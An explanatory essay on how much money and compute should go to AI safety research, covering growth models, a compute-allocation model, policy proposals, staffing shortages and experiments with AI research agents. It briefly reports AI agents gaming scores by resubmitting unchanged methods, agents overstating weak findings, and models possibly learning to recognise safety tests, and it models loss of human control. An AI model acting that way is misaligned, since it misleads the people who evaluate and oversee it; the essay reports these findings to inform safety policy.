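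Better policy can make faster development less harmful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society restricts dangerous uses, faster development can lower the total risk, even if it makes each step somewhat more dangerous, because people become more careful in response. They add that this depends on safety work that covers many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases is work of this kind because it protects against any number of laboratories, whereas safety equipment has to be installed in each one. AI safety includes both kinds of work, since every developer can use a published test but each has to guard its own models.

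### Whether anyone would raise the share in time

All these results about optimal policy assume a planner who weighs the danger correctly and acts on it. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that coordination matters more than wealth. He argues that countries and companies could already have low risk and high consumption if they could coordinate, but that if they can't, the fear that a rival will conquer them may drive them to build dangerous technology however rich they become. A commenter who agreed warned readers against changing their beliefs much because of a simple model.

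Aschenbrenner had already conceded that real societies are unlikely to spend the best amount, since protection from global catastrophe is a public good. He defended the planner as a rough guide to what future institutions will aim for. The 2024 paper goes further, accepting that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth, though it argues that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Policy failure on AI may well be both, because developers have too little reason to pay for everyone's safety and may have only a few years to get it right.

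The timescale bothered another reader in the thread, riceissa, who noted that the curves in the original paper span hundreds of years, while people who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, faster growth increases the risk of extinction over the first century. He acknowledged that observers hundreds of years later would still see only a rising hazard, which makes the theory almost impossible to test. In the 2024 simulation the hazard starts to fall within decades, but this is not a finding about the real world, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to make the graph clear.

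The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different problem. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the original model assumes that consumption creates the danger, but the most worrying risks probably come from advancing technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect the danger to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their new model withstands this criticism. In that model, the hazard does depend directly on technology, but society still lowers the hazard by giving up consumption, which would do little about a secret military project that sells nothing.

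One commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that stagnation might be better if risk is low today but would rise to a very high peak. Suppose today's technology carries a 0.01 per cent annual risk of catastrophe, and getting through the dangerous period carries a total risk of 20 per cent. A stagnant society would take more than 2,200 years to reach the same total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider only whether a catastrophe ever happens, so by their measure the stagnant society is still worse off. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably disagree.

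The exponents may also change. Better AI tools might make safety research more effective, which would raise β, or people might switch to safer products, which would lower ε. More powerful systems could lower β or raise ε.

### Choosing a rule

A fixed share is simple to write into law and hard to weaken quietly. One per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is now about 0.0035 per cent of American GDP. If AI revenue grew to 10 per cent of GDP, the same rule would raise 0.1 per cent of GDP, almost 30 times the current share. A fixed share of AI revenue may therefore achieve some of what a rising share of GDP would. It would not be enough if the hazard grew even faster than AI revenue.

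Alternatively, the share could rise with output. A legislature could start at 1 per cent and add a set amount each time output doubled. Nobody can derive that amount from data, however, as the gap between 2.1 and 8.5 per cent in the earlier examples shows. The schedule should probably follow world output or total computing power, because a small country's own growth is a poor measure of the danger it faces.

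Uncertainty about the exponents is a reason to plan for a rising share, because spending too little could do much more harm than spending too much. Suppose output has grown tenfold and society must choose between a share of 1 per cent and one of 8.5 per cent. The higher share lowers consumption by about 8 per cent. With γ at 2, people that rich would lose only 0.12 per cent of a year's wellbeing. If ε is 1 and β is one half, the higher share keeps the yearly hazard at 0.1 per cent instead of 0.32 per cent. For someone with 40 years left to live, the extra safety is worth about 70 times the wellbeing lost. The higher share is therefore worthwhile even if there is only a 1-in-70 chance that these exponents are right and the extra spending would otherwise do nothing. With log utility, the chance would have to be at least about 1 in 9. The argument fails if money buys very little safety.

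A share tied to measured risk would avoid paying for unneeded protection. But nobody can measure the risk of extinction, so the share would have to be based on signs such as failed safety tests or serious accidents. Developers would have a reason to hide these signs, and some dangers may give no warning. A successful safety programme could also lose funding, because fewer accidents would lower the share.

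Such a rule also reacts late. In the earlier example, a safety stock of 100 needed 20 a year of investment to stay constant. If an alarming accident led a country to double that investment, the stock would reach only 149 after three years, about halfway to its new level of 200. If AI became dangerous within months, the stock would hardly have changed by then.

The most defensible design seems to be a minimum share that rises with output, with more spent when measured risk is high. This would cost more than necessary if AI turned out to be fairly safe, but people would be much richer by then and could better afford to overspend.

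## Taking compute for safety from customers or from research

A minimum share for safety can also be a share of computing power, or compute. AI companies use the same chips to train new models, study their safety and serve customers, so a rule can reserve some of that compute for safety research. A company that reports a loss still has plenty of compute. But chips moved to safety research have to come from another use, and the proposals differ over which use should shrink.

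Gan's working paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares the two main sources of compute for safety, customers and capability research, and lists earlier pledges and proposals. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date on aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years. A fixed amount like this becomes a smaller share of a company's compute as the company grows. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20 per cent of its 2023 stock would be 1.25 per cent of its 2027 stock. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

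Also in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argued in *Science* that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. If the same share applied to compute, a laboratory that used 55 per cent of its compute for research of all kinds would devote at least about 18 per cent of its total compute to these purposes.

The AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo heads, according to Semafor, published the most detailed proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. The proposal would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent while auditors worked out how to enforce it.

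Two other proposals from 2026 are less specific. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for using the time gained from slower development to do safety research.

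| Proposal | Share for safety | Total to which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20%, over four years | Compute the company had secured by then |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third, including ethical use | AI research and development budgets |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 25%, starting at about 5% | All of a company's compute |
| Fist and colleagues, August 2026 | No percentage | Resources for the riskiest research, past a threshold |
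| Amodei, September 2026 | No percentage | Time gained from slower development |

### A laboratory with three uses for its compute

Gan's model divides a laboratory's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the starting split, which he calls full speed, capability research gets 50 per cent, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do all of a company's coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The stock of compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 per cent share gives safety research eight times as much compute at the end as at the start.

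The pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute spent on capability research, so a laboratory that halves its research share works at 71 per cent of its old pace. It finishes after 22 months instead of 18. The delay would be seven and a half months if compute did not grow. Growth shortens the delay because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

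The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its monthly hazard is:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk, the danger of having AI of a given capability. It is measured per month because a model in use has repeated chances to escape control. The step risk, k, is the danger of each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves every later hazard.

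Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory passes through a stage in one month, with a state risk of 3 per cent and a step risk of 3 per cent. If it takes two months, only the state risk doubles, and the total rises from 6 to 9 per cent. Taking two months is safer only if the laboratory has learned enough during earlier delays to cut that total by more than a third.

Safety knowledge grows each month by:

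0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)]

The first term in the bracket represents learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what staff find out by studying models already in use. The second term rises with the share of compute given to safety, but with diminishing returns, so tripling that share from 5 to 15 per cent speeds up learning by only 37 per cent.

### What customers may lose

Gan assumes a regulator who wants the lowest possible risk but must respect two limits. A service budget caps the value of the services customers lose compared with full speed. In the main results, the cap is 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. The regulator also may not delay any milestone by more than 12 months, because a rival might overtake the laboratory.

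If all of the compute for extra safety research comes from customers at a constant rate, their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.23 per cent and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.77 per cent. Customers lose 22 per cent of their compute but only 11.5 per cent of the value of their services, because that value rises with the square root of compute. Capability research keeps its 50 per cent, so every new capability still arrives on the same date. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent.

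Taking compute from research slows the laboratory. From this new split, moving one more percentage point of compute from research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, about three days. Safety researchers gain time before each dangerous stage, but the laboratory also spends longer at each stage. On balance, a point taken from research cuts the hazard by 25 per cent more than a point taken from customers.

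Customers also lose from delay, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research releases when it ends. In Gan's model, those chips are half of the laboratory's compute. If customers can use all of them, their share jumps to 95 per cent, and every month of delay postpones the jump. If chips built for training are no use to customers, their share returns to 45 per cent, and they lose much less by waiting.

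The next table converts Gan's figures into probabilities. It shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety when research has 50 per cent, safety has 14.77 per cent and customers have the rest.

| Who gives up the point | Fall in the probability of catastrophe | Services lost, as a share of the 18-month total | Fall in probability per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
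| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.26% | 1.1 points |
| Research, if customers can use the freed chips | 1.7 points | 2.11% | 0.8 points |
| Research, if they cannot | 1.7 points | 1.18% | 1.5 points |

Taking compute for safety from customers loses less value in the first case, and taking it from research loses less in the second. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 per cent of the compute after the takeoff period. At that share, finishing the takeoff period makes their service 34 per cent more valuable, since the square root of 63.5/35.23 is 1.34. If their share is lower, some of the compute for safety should come from research, and if it is higher, all of it should come from customers.

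The model contains no prices, so it doesn't determine whether customers, shareholders or taxpayers would pay for safety. Customers lose services whether the laboratory takes compute from them, which reduces services during the takeoff period, or from research, which makes the takeoff finish later.

### Why safety comes first in this model

Better timing lowers the probability of catastrophe from 57.7 to 51 per cent for the same total loss to customers. In the best customer-funded schedule that Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps to 5 per cent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. A simpler schedule lowers the probability to 52 per cent by giving safety 25.8 per cent of compute until capability is three-tenths of the way to its endpoint, and 5 per cent after that.

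"Early" here means most of the 18 months, because AI progress is slow at first and, by Gan's formulas, takes about 15 months to get halfway. The second half of the progress takes three months and contains three-quarters of the hazard. Safety research done then comes too late to prevent much of it. Early safety work also takes less from customers, because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models at the start, so a given share of compute would have produced less for them.

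In the growth models of the previous section, by contrast, the safety share rises as people get richer. Gan gives three reasons for the difference. His service budget weights a unit of service equally at every date, the danger ends with the takeoff period, and learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount of compute. The last assumption seems doubtful, because a team with eight times as many chips can run more experiments. If learning also rose with the square root of the amount, the growth of compute would no longer favour early spending, but the other two reasons would remain.

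The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when the dangers are greatest and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. It criticises its own compute minimums for adding most of the extra time at lower levels of capability. In Gan's model, early delays are useful because they let researchers build up knowledge before the dangerous stages. When he allows cuts to capability research, the best schedules make most of the cuts near the start.

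Much depends on whether AI will speed up safety research too. Gan assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff period, but in his main case safety research becomes no more productive. For safety's share to rise relative to customers' share, the productivity of safety research would have to grow by a factor of more than about 3.2. If AI sped up safety research as much as Gan assumes it speeds up capability research, saving more compute for later could be better.

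### Where the probabilities come from

The 75 per cent and the 18 months are assumptions that the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example". It suggested that strict limits on risk might lower the 75 per cent to around 40 per cent, and Gan adjusted the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would have that effect. The fall from 75 to 51 per cent therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much researchers can learn in a year.

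The best schedule that takes compute from customers lowers the probability to 14 per cent if it starts at 25 per cent instead, and to 2.6 per cent if it starts at 5 per cent. The threshold stays at 63.5 per cent in each case, because Gan scales the whole hazard up or down together. Someone who thinks the danger is small can therefore accept his reasoning about where the compute should come from without accepting his scenario.

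The size of the benefit is much less certain. If safety research were a quarter as productive, with the underlying dangers unchanged, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 98 per cent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent would lower it only to 97. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI has overtaken the best experts, perhaps because a system still under human control can help to align its successors. If the hazard instead continued at its final level, declining only as safety knowledge grew, the probability under the same policy would be 99 per cent. The threshold would hardly move, but catastrophe would be so likely that it would matter little whether the compute came from customers or from research.

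Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and he says he checked all the output. He found the best schedules by testing a limited set of rules, so better ones may exist.

### Larger sacrifices

At a budget of 11.5 per cent, it makes little difference whether the compute for safety is taken from research as well as from customers. The table gives the lowest probabilities Gan found when the laboratory can change its shares twelve times.

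| Services customers may lose | Only customers pay | Research may also pay; customers can use freed chips | Research may also pay; they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Each further cut hurts customers more as their share of compute shrinks. Under the largest budget, a constant rule that takes safety compute from customers would leave them with 4.3 per cent of the compute. Above a budget of about 30 per cent, taking additional safety compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

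The AI Futures Project asks for a much larger change. By Gan's equations, a laboratory that gave 70 per cent of its compute to customers, 25 to safety and 5 to capability research would need about 33 months to finish. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to roughly 12 per cent. If the safety work sped up capability as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, which is the AI Futures Project's own assumption, the takeoff period would last about 28 months and the probability would be roughly 19 per cent. (Neither source contains this calculation.)

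The 33-month version breaks Gan's 12-month limit on delays. If customers could use the freed chips, they would get 70 per cent of the compute during development instead of 45, but they would wait 15 more months for the finished system and 95 per cent of the compute. By Gan's measure, their net loss would be more than three times the value of all the services they would have received in the original 18 months, or about thirty times his main budget. Whether that is too much depends on what people would give up to avoid a 75 per cent risk of losing control, which the service budget does not measure.

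### How laboratories divide their compute now

The better source also depends on the share of compute that a laboratory already spends on capability research. Taking one percentage point from a share of 65 per cent is a proportionally smaller cut than taking it from 50 per cent, so the delay is only 0.09 months. If the research share is above 64 per cent, some of the compute for safety should come from research, however many of the freed chips customers can use afterwards. If the share is below 42 per cent, all of it should come from customers, even if they couldn't use any of the freed chips.

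Real laboratories fall on both sides of the upper limit. Gan takes the last row of the table below and the bound for 2025 from Anthropic's prospectus, and the other figures are estimates he cites. All the figures are shares of spending on compute, which may differ from shares of the chips in use.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending | Who should pay, by Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% on research and development | Research as well |
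| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% on research and development | Depends on whether customers can use the freed chips |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% on research and development; at least 62% on everything except paying customers | Depends on whether customers can use the freed chips |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% on everything except paying customers | Research as well |

Of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most $2.4 billion therefore went to serving paying customers, and at least $6.5 billion went to everything else. The $8.9 billion includes cloud fees, data centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

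"Everything else" covers free users and the company's internal use of Claude as well as research. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs* gives a figure for safety, which Gan reports as about 6 per cent of research compute. Staff produced it by labelling one week of work as best they could. Bengio and his co-authors wanted a third, though they were counting budgets and included ethical use.

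If exactly 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending went to everything except paying customers, and safety took 6 per cent of the research part, it would be a close call whether capability research exceeded Gan's limit of 64 per cent of all compute spending. It would fall below that limit if free users and internal use took more than about 5 per cent of the total. Gan accepts that the true research share may be below his limit, but he still concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research.

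Gan has another reason for this. Anthropic's prospectus states that demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's supply, and that Anthropic is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company sells customers less compute than they would buy because it values research more than the revenue it gives up. Research is valuable to the company partly because it helps it stay ahead of rivals, and a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would probably allow less compute for research than the company chooses.

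Anthropic would probably resist such a cut more than any other. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had already postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The company can't easily avoid choosing what to cut by buying more chips, because much of this capacity must be booked years in advance.

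The answer for Anthropic changed within about a year, and OpenAI's changed in the opposite direction between 2024 and 2025. Under Gan's rule, a law that permanently named one source would soon be wrong for some companies. The service budget's formula matters even more than the research share. Gan uses a square root to describe how quickly extra compute loses value for customers. With a fourth root, the threshold rises from 63.5 to 240 per cent, so research should always give up some of the compute. With an exponent of three-quarters, it falls to 43 per cent, and customers should give up all of it even if they couldn't use the freed chips. He describes this curvature as a choice about how to value services, and no one has measured it over the long run.

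### Telling safety compute from capability compute

All of these rules require someone to check how the chips are used. Inspectors can count chips, and cloud companies can see whether a job is training a model or answering customers' requests. It is much harder to tell whether an experiment serves safety or capability. For example, a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning can help people both notice deception and train a stronger model.

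A laboratory could cheat by reporting capability research as safety work. If it took 9.77 points of compute from customers, as in Gan's constant rule, and used them this way, then by his equations the takeoff period would end about a month early, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to roughly 77 per cent instead of falling to 58.

The AI Futures Project expects that regulators would find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capability research, because companies know more than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of the two. It therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of everything they do with their safety compute. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly need to check that the work was public.

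However, a company that must publish its safety research may run the experiments on older or simpler systems to keep its best code secret, which makes the results less useful. The proposal allows exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors to approve others. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capability was published. Starting the minimum at 5 per cent limits the damage if companies use all of it for capability research. The AI Futures Project would raise the minimum only once the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress.

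Publishing removes much of a company's reason to cheat, but it doesn't make an advance in capability less dangerous. If one laboratory's safety team publishes a faster way to train models, every competitor can use it, including those in countries without a safety minimum. A second option, which the AI Futures Project considers competitive with the first, avoids this by letting companies keep their results private. Auditors would verify that the work concerned safety, estimate how much it would improve the company's own models, and adjust the minimum accordingly, although publication was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

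A laboratory could also use compute labelled as serving customers to produce training data. It could sell its model to an outside firm that used it to generate the data, then buy the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices and place auditors inside the companies with the same access as a senior employee. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

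The accounts for such an audit don't exist yet. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as a single pool, which the company plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for independent auditors of their internal controls, but Gan notes that the accord reserves no compute for safety research.

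He also tests what happens when honest safety work advances capability as a side effect. Ten of his 13 versions of how safety research might work have no such effect. In those, a regulator who must fix the shares in advance, without knowing which version is true, does at most 0.28 percentage points worse than one who knows. With the side effect, the gap can reach 5.9 points at the main budget. Safety work then speeds up development, so customers lose less and an informed regulator could have taken more compute for safety within the same budget.

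## Turning money and compute into safety, and what is lost on the way

A company that reserves a quarter of its chips for safety research still needs people who know what to run on them, and a government that raises $1 billion for safety still needs somebody to decide who should get the money. Money can increase some inputs to safety capacity within days and others only over years.

### Why twice the money buys less than twice the research

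Diminishing returns means that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a given period before the results per dollar drop sharply.

Suppose an institute runs ten research projects a year. Each needs one senior researcher at $300,000, three juniors at $150,000 each and $250,000 of compute, so a project costs $1 million. A donor then doubles the institute's budget. After a year of searching, it finds only two more senior researchers, who want $450,000 each, and it has to raise the pay of the other ten to match. It spends the rest on extra juniors and compute, which make each team 10 per cent more productive.

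| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million | $20 million |
| Senior researchers | 10 | 12 |
| Pay for senior researchers | $3 million | $5.4 million |
| Three juniors for each of them | $4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| Basic compute | $2.5 million | $3 million |
| Extra juniors and compute | 0 | $6.2 million |
| Output, in projects | 10 | 13.2 |

Doubling the budget buys 32 per cent more research. The additional projects cost about $3.1 million each, three times as much as the original ones. The institute would do better if the donor raised its budget gradually. If it could increase its senior staff by a quarter each year, it would double their number in just over three years.

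### Researchers and grantmakers

Senior researchers are scarce in reality too. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented juniors entering the field and too few experienced people to supervise them, even where organisations had money. Organisations therefore hire mostly people who need little supervision, which leaves juniors with few places to gain experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations in June. Of these, 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles and only 6 per cent were open to people early in their careers. Advertised jobs are an imperfect guide, because organisations fill many senior posts through personal contacts.

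Higher pay can attract experienced people, but it often only moves them between employers. Nolan reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025) that AI companies were already using very high salaries and strict non-compete agreements to keep their best researchers. An institute adds someone to the safety field only if it hires from capability work or another profession rather than from a company's safety team, and that person may need years of training.

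Nobody has a reliable count of safety researchers. In May 2026, a commenter on an online forum extrapolated the growth in an earlier count and estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and governance. An employee of a large funder replied that this was probably too low because the earlier count had missed company staff and academics. Olson (2026) looked only at the companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and estimated that their safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figure as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. It adds that nobody has defined what counts as safety work at these companies.

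By a rough count, 1,400 people work on AI safety. One per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, about $1 billion a year, would come to over $700,000 for each of them. Jones's 1 per cent of American GDP would come to more than $220 million each. Most of a budget that size would have to pay for people who don't yet work on safety, or for something other than people.

The people who give out the money may be scarcer still. Luke Muehlhauser works for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, which gave over $400 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. He writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money usually stays in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours similarly warns in its career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that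 much of the new money might take years to reach projects.

Both sources have an interest in the matter, since Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He added that another fund moves millions with temporary grantmakers who study applications for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and that some are waiting for a review. He expects the new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than judging applications.

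Coefficient's shortage of grantmakers is therefore partly due to how selective it chooses to be. It could spend its money sooner if it lowered its standards, but it would probably get worse results per dollar. A public safety fund would face the same choice, and a law requiring it to spend all its income each year would push it to lower its standards.

### Compute, time, access and trust

Compute is easier to buy. A company can move chips from one project to another within days, and an outside researcher can rent them, although very large amounts have to be booked far ahead. Many useful experiments need little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents search for ways to make small models safer, and each attempt used one chip for about half an hour. With more chips, researchers can run more experiments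 or use larger models, but somebody still has to think of an experiment worth running.

Money can speed up research only where the work can run in parallel. The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each problem. With five agents working in parallel and half an hour per attempt, the attempts take 15 hours of training. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for three days, the same search would take 90 days. With 150 sets of chips, researchers could finish in three days, but no attempt could build on another's results. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem because the failures of more capable systems may show up only in long tasks.

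Some research also requires models that only their developers can access. People interviewed by MATS Research said that outsiders cannot study how safety methods work in the leading companies' products, where a change has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Chen and colleagues did most of their work on small models that anyone can download, but in their last experiment they used an unfinished version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic. Even with ten times their budget, an independent group would have needed Anthropic's consent or a law requiring access to use that model.

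Public institutions need both staff and trust. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes the official testing bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union as small teams with the authority to test advanced models but not yet the means to do it well. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, some of them to help close this gap. Within a year, more money could pay for contractors, computers and better tests, but it could not give an agency a record of fair decisions. Without that record, companies will hesitate to share their secrets and the public will doubt the results. Money from the companies being tested could even reduce trust in the agency if those companies had a say in how it used the money.

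### Can AI agents do the research?

If AI systems could do safety research themselves, the shortage of people would matter much less. Chen and colleagues tested their ability to do this on ten known failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick prompt, and reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task).

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model and received a combined score on three to five tests. It then saw what the others had tried and started again. Agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained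 model on a test the agents knew nothing about. Selected methods kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times the size.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to find a method that beat the best human idea. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working that long would cost $128. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

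Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of many attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error that had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would typically be about five points too high. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas. The experiment shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than people.

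In a smaller experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained the early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is a promising sign that AI could help align its successors, but the audit covers only those ten failures, and the early version had already received some safety training.

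Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much less reason for optimism. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, chips for experiments and $3,000 of model use. The researchers then graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

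The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as important findings and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it, so a bigger budget would evidently not have improved these papers.

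Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but the work was bad enough that this probably made little difference. A second test of one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better.

The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The more likely explanation is the task. Chen's agents received a score after every attempt, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Safety research includes both kinds of work:

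| Safety task | Can someone check the answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model resist known trick prompts | Mostly | Tests can count how often it still fails |
| Reproducing a published experiment | Yes | The original result is available |
| Finding dangers that no test covers yet | No | Nobody knows what to measure |
| Supervising work that people can't judge | No | A human grader may approve mistakes |
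| Showing that a model is safe in every situation | Not in general | The number of situations is practically unlimited |

The last limit is partly mathematical. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks. No known method therefore stays practical as networks grow. For systems that can run any program, no method can always give an answer. Researchers can still verify narrower properties of particular systems.

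Even the first row is marked only "mostly", because a good score may be misleading. In an experiment from the same paper, models trained on texts about safety testing refused more harmful requests on safety tests. They may have learned to recognise a test instead of becoming safer. Some of Chen's agents also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

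Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in directing research agents, especially in coming up with ideas. These findings may be compatible, because the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* were creating new tests, whereas Chen's agents already had theirs. People may still be needed to design a good test, but not to find the method once that test exists. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that agents were poor at locating reward hacks, so people can't yet rely on them to check each other.

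Automating safety research can do harm when nobody can check the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that flawed human judgment may let an agent's mistakes pass unnoticed. A laboratory could then release a dangerous system because it trusted a large body of wrong research.

Automation therefore shifts the shortage of people without ending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of safety work has a checkable answer and that agents do this part 20 times as fast. The other 40 per cent takes as long as before, so the work overall goes only 2.3 times as fast. If 80 per cent were checkable, it would go 4.2 times as fast. Gan's threshold of about 3.2 lies between these two figures. Above that threshold, safety's share of compute should rise relative to customers' share.

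Experienced people may become even more valuable. According to MATS Research, senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they stop hiring juniors, they will also stop training the seniors they will need later.

### How automation changes the price of safety

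AI can speed up both capability research and safety research. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, asks how this affects the safety tax, the investment needed to stay safe as AI becomes more powerful. The tax rises if AI automates capability research first and falls if it automates safety research first.

For example, assume a laboratory stays safe if it does one unit of safety research for every four units of capability research. Without automation, it needs to spend 20 per cent of its research budget on safety. The table shows how this share changes when AI makes a dollar of each kind of research more productive.

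| Capability research per dollar | Safety research per dollar | Safety share of the research budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 20% |
| 10 times as much | 10 times as much | 20% |
| 10 times as much | Twice as much | 56% |
| Twice as much | 10 times as much | 5% |

A law that fixed the share at 20 per cent would be far too weak in the third case and wasteful in the fourth. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it need not stay at one to four.

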